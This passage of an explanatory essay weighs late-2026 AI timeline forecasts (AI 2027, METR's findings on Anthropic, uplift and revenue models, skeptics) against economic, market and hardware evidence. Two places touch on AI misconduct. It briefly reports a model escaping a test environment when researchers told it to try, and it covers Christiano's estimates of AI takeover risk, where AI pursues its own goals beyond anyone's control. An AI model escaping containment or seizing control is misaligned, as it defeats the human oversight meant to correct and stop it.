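| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
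| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave two main reasons for April's change. Horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the group had previously assumed. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one. That cut was reasonable, but it was a judgment he made without a measurement that required it. At a four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

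The August medians are very uncertain. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. In August, Lifland and colleagues also admitted that they had never been clear whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if everyone went as fast as technically possible. They chose the second, so the later rows of the table aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

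### Grading the scenario

Since AI 2027 gives dates for many small events, its authors can compare its pace with reality. In an early grading, they put actual progress at 65% of the scenario's speed. Second Thoughts objected that this average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while estimated research uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. An AI 2027 author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

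By August the estimate of actual progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, partly because the group dropped some older predictions and estimated uplift separately for public and internal models. Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the automated coder in the scenario arrives around the end of 2026.

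AI 2027 predicted AI's hacking abilities well. FutureSearch's review of the scenario's first year compares its late-2025 section with what Claude Mythos Preview did in spring 2026, when it found thousands of serious security flaws and escaped from a test environment after researchers told it to try. The scenario also had Chinese models lagging by roughly six months, close to the four months on Epoch's index. It was wrong about the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened by mid-2026. The largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the group had chosen.

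AI 2027 deserves some credit for getting such things right, since most people in early 2025 would have called the scenario too fast. But all the graded events come before the intelligence explosion. They show that AI 2027 predicted gradual progress in AI well, but they are much weaker evidence for its account of what happens once AI does the research.

### Uplift and revenue instead of task lengths

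In August the group also gave time horizons a smaller role in its forecasts. The forecasters didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, and they pointed out that people disagree strongly about whether doubling times will get shorter, which can change the date enormously. This is similar to titotal's complaint.

They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the method assumes that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is u today and an automated coder corresponds to U, the wait is

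D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo used 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the automated coder and five months for D. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. His full model gives an earlier date, because AI speeds up its own improvement along the way.

The formula's weak point is today's uplift, because estimates of it vary enough to give very different dates. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for research work as a whole.

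| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder (U = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Revenue is the other new input. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, so the group guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn and works out when models will reach the corresponding score. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

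Horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is less striking because all three feed into one model with one forecast of computing power, and the forecasters chose every parameter themselves. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his numbers.

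### What METR's report changed

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. By the group's calculation in November, this implied that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the scenario, although a closely related quantity had lagged furthest behind in the early grading.

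Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
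| A toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming that the loop sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method simulates thousands of futures with different parameters and discards those in which AI isn't yet speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Very few remain, and their parameters are unusually favourable to fast progress. The February date is therefore right only if the model is sound and the real world is one of its rare cases. It seems at least as likely that the model is wrong somewhere. The forecasters looked for an error and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

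The forecasters combined these results with their own judgement. Besides the forecast for 2027, they gave individual estimates of 35% to 65% for the chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

They say that METR's report was the single biggest source of the change. The report is a fragile basis for it, because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi. In that case, much of the reason for the November update would disappear. The other methods only partly protect against this, because most of them also start from figures about Anthropic.

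Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without any slowdown. He also complains that people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That is a little unfair, because both companies benefit when outsiders believe such claims, so an outside check was worth waiting for.

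### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's views shifted in the same direction during the same weeks. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with nobody, including the US president, able to stop them.

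In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano guesses that the chance of an AI takeover is "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and lower if they take more care. He thinks no quantitative model can calculate this probability.

A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people could hardly compete with it or control it. This is a stricter milestone than top-expert-dominating AI, so his estimate is not far from the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%.

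He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Two months earlier, in September, he had put it at 4%, and at 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Over those two months, his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds.

Some of his evidence is independent of METR. A Center for AI Safety benchmark uses freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. By his account, AI did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does about 40% now. He also says AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and he suspects machine learning could be next. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he concedes machine learning is messier than mathematics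 and needs more computing power, though companies are also investing far more in automating it. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as Wang's, because researchers can't check a new training method as quickly as a proof.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, introduced the lectures. He had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years. After hearing Christiano say it could happen in 18 months, he called the prospect "terrifying" and planned to tell the leaders of the 27 EU countries at a summit in Dublin, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Christiano persuaded Hinton to take the shorter timeline seriously, so Hinton's reaction shouldn't count as a second forecast.

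In September, Hinton had also signed a more measured statement with 21 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that most complex AI research projects that take people months could be automated within two years, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports a weaker claim, that some tentative extrapolations suggest this level of automation by mid-2028. Two of the trends behind the forecast come from Anthropic, the share of its code that AI writes and the share of its research that Claude leads. The researchers wanted companies to report how much of their research they had automated, regulators to place inspectors inside the companies, and governments to be able to pause work that fails safety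 standards.

### Why others expect a longer wait

People who expect later dates accept many of the same facts, but they disagree about what AI still lacks and how hard it will be to add.

One missing ability is research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher needs but an automated coder doesn't. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. But P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that models did badly at designing evaluations, a task without checkable answers. If taste on checkable problems carries over to problems that can't be checked this way, 2027 is a plausible date for a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, companies could have superb AI programmers for years before they could do without human researchers.

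Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, is mainly concerned about reliability. He called AI 2027 a work of fiction, and in September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he also told Business Insider he sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out soon. That view is compatible with AI automating research soon, since such AI might not kill anybody.

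There is good evidence that AI's reliability depends on the kind of task. A forecaster at Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises that estimate to about 20 times. On typical jobs inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, so the same model may handle easy-to-check tasks 40 to 60 times as long as the typical company jobs it can handle. Naam's comparison of real tasks with the charts also suggests that reliability varies by task.

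Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran Tesla's self-driving work, estimated in an interview with Patel that AGI is about a decade away (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He thinks each further step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. An agent that has to get 50 steps right in a row would finish about 60% of its jobs at 99% reliability per step, and about 95% at 99.9%. Karpathy gave his estimate before the results of autumn 2026, so he may have changed it since.

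Patel also said that models don't keep learning from what they do. A new employee is often useless for a month and valuable after a year, whereas a model starts each job much as it started the last. Patel has made this argument for a year and a half and still expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Kokotajlo thinks such weaknesses will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. He may be right, but his view assumes that AI that learns poorly can discover how to learn well.

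Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system has to learn how the physical world works, and that it can learn too little of this from text. He could be right and the singularity could still come early, because language models that never reach human-level intelligence might still be good enough at AI research to find a method that does.

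Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because of the cost of computing power, according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum of his writing about AI and compute. If each equal gain takes ten times as much computing power as the one before, then once training takes up a company's whole budget, and the budget triples each year, the next gain takes about two years. Ord's argument would be stronger if the recent acceleration had come from faster growth in training compute, but METR is confident that it didn't at Anthropic.

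The clearest account of the disagreement comes from Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, whose estimates of returns to research appear among the evidence on self-improvement. Kokotajlo thinks AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could use them so much more efficiently that they would cause runaway progress. Erdil told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

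The table sets out the milestone each person has in mind.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| The 22 researchers | AI does most months-long AI research projects | Possible by about autumn 2028 |
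| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even Erdil's is high enough to justify serious plans. That seems right, since a 10% risk is too large to ignore even if the median forecast is 2040.

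### Evidence or mood

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder two years earlier, and Lifland moved his two and a half years earlier. Revisions this large could reasonably make readers doubt the next forecast, although a forecaster who never changed a date in a year like 2026 would have been ignoring a great deal. A better test is whether outsiders could have predicted the revisions, because if a forecaster's dates always move earlier, readers can make that adjustment themselves. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions, which is to its credit, though the last three revisions were all in the same direction.

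The size of each change should also match the evidence behind it. When Christiano went from 50% to two-thirds on continued acceleration, he needed evidence only twice as likely if acceleration continues as if it doesn't. METR's report could easily be that strong. Lifland's change was larger. In August, his chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 was between 10% and 50%. Suppose it was 20%. A superhuman AI researcher would hardly come sooner, so his chance of that was 20% at most. Raising that to more than even odds requires evidence at least four times as likely if the milestone is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. A redacted report with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 might be that strong, but only when combined with the other trends.

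Several specialists also changed their forecasts together, which makes the change look better supported than it is. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR, Christiano cites METR's findings as agreeing with his own, and Hinton was repeating Christiano. A mistake in METR's analysis would therefore weaken all three forecasts.

The forecasters will know much more by the end of 2027. By then, Erdil expects AI to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. However, it may be hard to tell whether the condition about a slowdown has been met. Three weeks after the November update, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and the forecasters have not said how long a delay must be to count.

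## Evidence from the wider economy, hardware and financial markets

The forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 relied mostly on evidence from inside a few AI companies. If a singularity were near, economists would also expect workers to produce much more per hour, the owners of machines to take a growing share of income, and interest rates to rise as investors anticipated the change. Some of these figures have moved in that direction in 2026, but by amounts that have more ordinary explanations. The lack of larger changes is weaker evidence against a singularity than it seems, because AI could take over AI research before it changed much else.

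### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed the best-known set of economic tests for a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines a singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, which would double its output in under four years.

Better computers alone can't bring about a singularity, because production also takes labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which Nordhaus measures with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, businesses keep shifting toward ever cheaper computing until machines do nearly all the work of making more machines, and growth has no upper limit. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold growth back, and better computers eventually make no difference.

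In his simulation, the number of workers stays constant, computers improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades, then soars after about 70 years. Wages also rise extremely fast, even though labour's share of income falls toward zero.

Nordhaus then looked for six signs of such an economy in American data up to about 2015. Four results were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. In one of the positive results, capital's share of income was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which at the observed pace would happen around 2100.

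The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's rating on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
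| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information's share of capital is rising | Positive, more than a century away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped as too hard to measure |

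Of the 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. Stanford's researchers see "no decisive evidence". They rate an indicator mild or strong if it falls in the top fifth of the range they would expect if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so chance alone would produce two or three such ratings. The actual number is six, but several of the indicators overlap. Both strong ratings also come from trends that began long before ChatGPT, and the method deliberately counts an old trend as evidence if it continues.

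One of the added indicators is directly relevant to the loop in Altman's essay, in which robots build more robots. It measures the share of people's spending on electronics that ultimately pays for machines and other capital throughout the supply chain. At 100%, the industry could reproduce itself without human labour, but the share is flat or falling slightly.

A more basic problem with Nordhaus's estimate of a century is that his model leaves out Good's loop. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in his simulation accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Computers improve by 10% a year however intelligent they become. His tests are good evidence that ordinary automation was not about to cause explosive growth, but AI that did AI research would raise that 10% rate, and trends up to 2015 can't show when that might start.

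### Productivity and adoption

American productivity growth has improved modestly. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 3.6% in the headline is that quarter's growth at an annual rate. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At the newer rate, it would double in 32 years instead of 47.

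Labour's share of output also fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A fall is what we would expect to see if Nordhaus's singularity were approaching, but capital's share is still only 47%. Rising at 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic view, based on the theory that productivity follows a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which holds productivity down, and benefit later. The Stanford expert thought the benefits had begun to arrive in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. The theory is reasonable, but growth over the latest year is slightly below the average since 2019, which includes three years before ChatGPT.

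AI use may still be too shallow to change the national figures much. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to about 22% in the eight months to July 2026. If that pace continued, half of firms would use it by early 2031. A firm that uses AI for one task counts the same in these figures as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

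The share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure of how much people rely on it. For generative AI, that share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI let people do that work in two-thirds of the time, it would save about 1.9% of all hours, a one-off gain spread over the years of adoption. Even a very useful tool would be hard to detect in productivity data at that level of use.

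### More code, few more releases

AI's economic effects should appear first in the software industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

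Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports that developers using AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues think human work on the remaining steps holds back the gains. They estimate a very low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, 0.25. If the two start with equal weight, even unlimited AI effort could raise output by only 26%.

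The study has limits, some of which Quartz (2026) describes. It covers public code but not companies' internal software. Agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, and code may reach users months after it is written. Flat demand for apps is also weak evidence about AI research, because people have limited time for apps, whereas an AI company can use every improvement to its training code. The finding about bottlenecks is more relevant, because research code also needs testing and someone to decide whether it was worth writing.

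### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake in the future, so market prices might show what they believe about AI before it affects output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are the price to watch. In a standard model the real rate is roughly

r = δ + θg + p

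where δ is how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption, θ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a jump later, and p is the yearly chance of extinction.

People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. If people discount the future by 1% a year (δ = 1%) and the value of extra spending falls in proportion as they get richer (θ = 1), expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add another five percentage points. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly, which makes them an unusually attractive test.

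Using data from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that long-term real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. They calculated real rates using surveys of expected inflation. In an earlier forum post, they had concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real interest rates are no longer low. On 23 November 2026, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.78% after inflation, up about one percentage point in a year, and thirty-year bonds yielded 3.19% (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). On 19 November, the Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.903%, the highest rate at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). Stanford's tracker now classes real interest rates as mild evidence, after classing them as neutral in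 an earlier edition.

We can roughly estimate how much belief in AI this could represent if we assume that a transformation or a catastrophe would make a bond's repayment worthless to its owner. A rise in yield from 1.8% to 2.8% lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 9%. If AI caused the entire rise, investors had added about nine percentage points to the chance of such an event within ten years. If they had moved from no chance to 50%, the yield would be about 9%.

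But many other things can raise interest rates. With inflation at 3.8%, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps in real yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* also lists government borrowing and a loss of confidence in economic policy as causes. Companies competing for money to build data centres can also push rates up, even if nobody involved expects a singularity.

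The timing doesn't point clearly to AI either. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November, the day after METR's report on Anthropic, to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). On 22 November, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, and the next day the yield was lower than a week earlier. The investment firm PIMCO finds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI releases since 2023. In the standard model, that would mean the releases led investors to expect less growth or less danger.

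Economists also disagree about how the prospect of transformative AI should affect interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the existing ones, so someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2035 might save more. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), richer households end up controlling more of the AI workforce, so people compete to accumulate capital. Lenders then require enough interest to make up for forgoing that opportunity, and one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

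Traders might be uninformed. They may also have little reason to correct the price, since they couldn't collect on a bet on extinction and might not need the winnings from a bet on universal abundance, but they could still profit when other investors changed their minds. Low rates in 2023 were some evidence that investors with a lot to lose did not expect transformative AI soon. The higher rates of 2026 are much less informative, because a modest rise in expectations of transformative AI would explain them about as well as a war and a budget deficit would.

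Companies' own investment implies that they expect an outcome between the two extremes. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the largest technology firms' spending makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, which would be an enormous gain for one sector but not a singularity.

### Power, memory and chips

Physical limits affect training and deployment differently. Training needs a large number of chips working closely together for months, while deployment needs enough chips in total, wherever they are, to serve everyone who wants to use the model.

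| Limit | Scale | What it mainly holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | About 946 megawatts at the largest operating AI data centre | Training |
| Power across the country | About 500 gigawatts of average US generation | Deployment |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 chip (2022), 288 on its B300 (2025) | Both |
| A new data centre | 122 days for xAI's first Colossus, in an existing building; often years elsewhere | Both |
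| A new chip factory | More than three years for TSMC's first in Arizona | Both, once existing factories are full |

The largest AI data center by power capacity is xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would need about 15 gigawatts in 2030 and 60 gigawatts in 2032, when it would use roughly an eighth of American electricity. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, which makes the power easier to find but the run harder to manage. Training can probably keep growing for several years, but this kind of growth can't last much beyond a decade.

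Memory may be a tighter limit than power. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Micron has said that this memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. New factories would relieve the shortage, but one started in 2027 may not produce much before 2030.

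These limits matter far more for replacing workers than for automating AI research. As an illustration, if one chip could do one person's job and used two kilowatts including cooling, replacing the roughly 160 million employed Americans would take 320 gigawatts. That is nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity, and as much as 340 sites the size of Colossus 2 would use. Ten thousand automated AI researchers would need 20 megawatts, about 2% of the power of one such site. Their experiments would need far more, but a company could start Good's loop on chips it already owns.

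More efficient computing will ease the power limit somewhat. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. So far the build-out is barely visible in national energy data. Stanford rates growth in electricity generation as mild evidence and growth in total energy use as neutral.

### AI as normal technology

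The slow spread of AI is central to the main alternative to singularity forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it over decades and remain in control of it, not because they consider it unimportant.

They separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use those products. The last stage, diffusion, is usually the slowest. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's example that under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of paying ones were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. A company can remove that delay by switching the feature on for everyone, but it can't change a hospital's procedures or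 a court's rules of evidence that way.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. Developers would still have to turn a self-improving model into a product, and people would still have to learn to use it. The coding study is good evidence for their view because gains shrank at each step between an agent and a user.

But the argument is weakest inside the companies that build AI. Their researchers can start using a new model the day it finishes training, don't need a regulator's permission, and know better than anyone how to use it. If AI research is all that has to be automated, only a few thousand people in a workforce of 160 million need to adopt AI. An intelligence explosion among them could run for months without changing national productivity or the share of firms that use AI, which is 22%.

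Narayanan seems to leave room for this. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he added that he wasn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. The exception for a discontinuity concedes quite a lot, because Good's argument predicts one. It also makes the framework harder to refute with economic data, since steady growth would support it and a sudden break would fall outside it.

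Supporters of an early explosion have a similar problem. If they expect no economic signs until very late, years of ordinary growth can't count against them. The two views do differ about some things that people could observe sooner:

| Observation | If adoption sets the pace | If an explosion is beginning inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in algorithms on a fixed stock of chips | Speeds up, then levels off as human decisions and experiments become the bottleneck | Speeds up further with each generation of models |
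| People's role in AI research | Shifts to choosing and checking work, and stays necessary | Shrinks until removing them no longer slows the work |
| Time from a new ability to wide use | Stays at several years | Falls, because AI does much of the work of installing itself |
| Software releases compared with code written | Stay far behind | Catch up as AI takes over testing and review |
| National productivity growth | Rises by perhaps a point or two | Looks much the same at first, then passes any earlier rate |

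The first two rows are the most useful because they could distinguish the views before the economy changes, but only the companies can measure them well. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't settle the question in the first row, since one large increase is consistent with both views. A second doubling with about the same growth in chips would be hard to explain if AI is a normal technology. If AI were doing most of the research by 2028 and the pace had stopped rising, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right on the point where their argument looked weakest.
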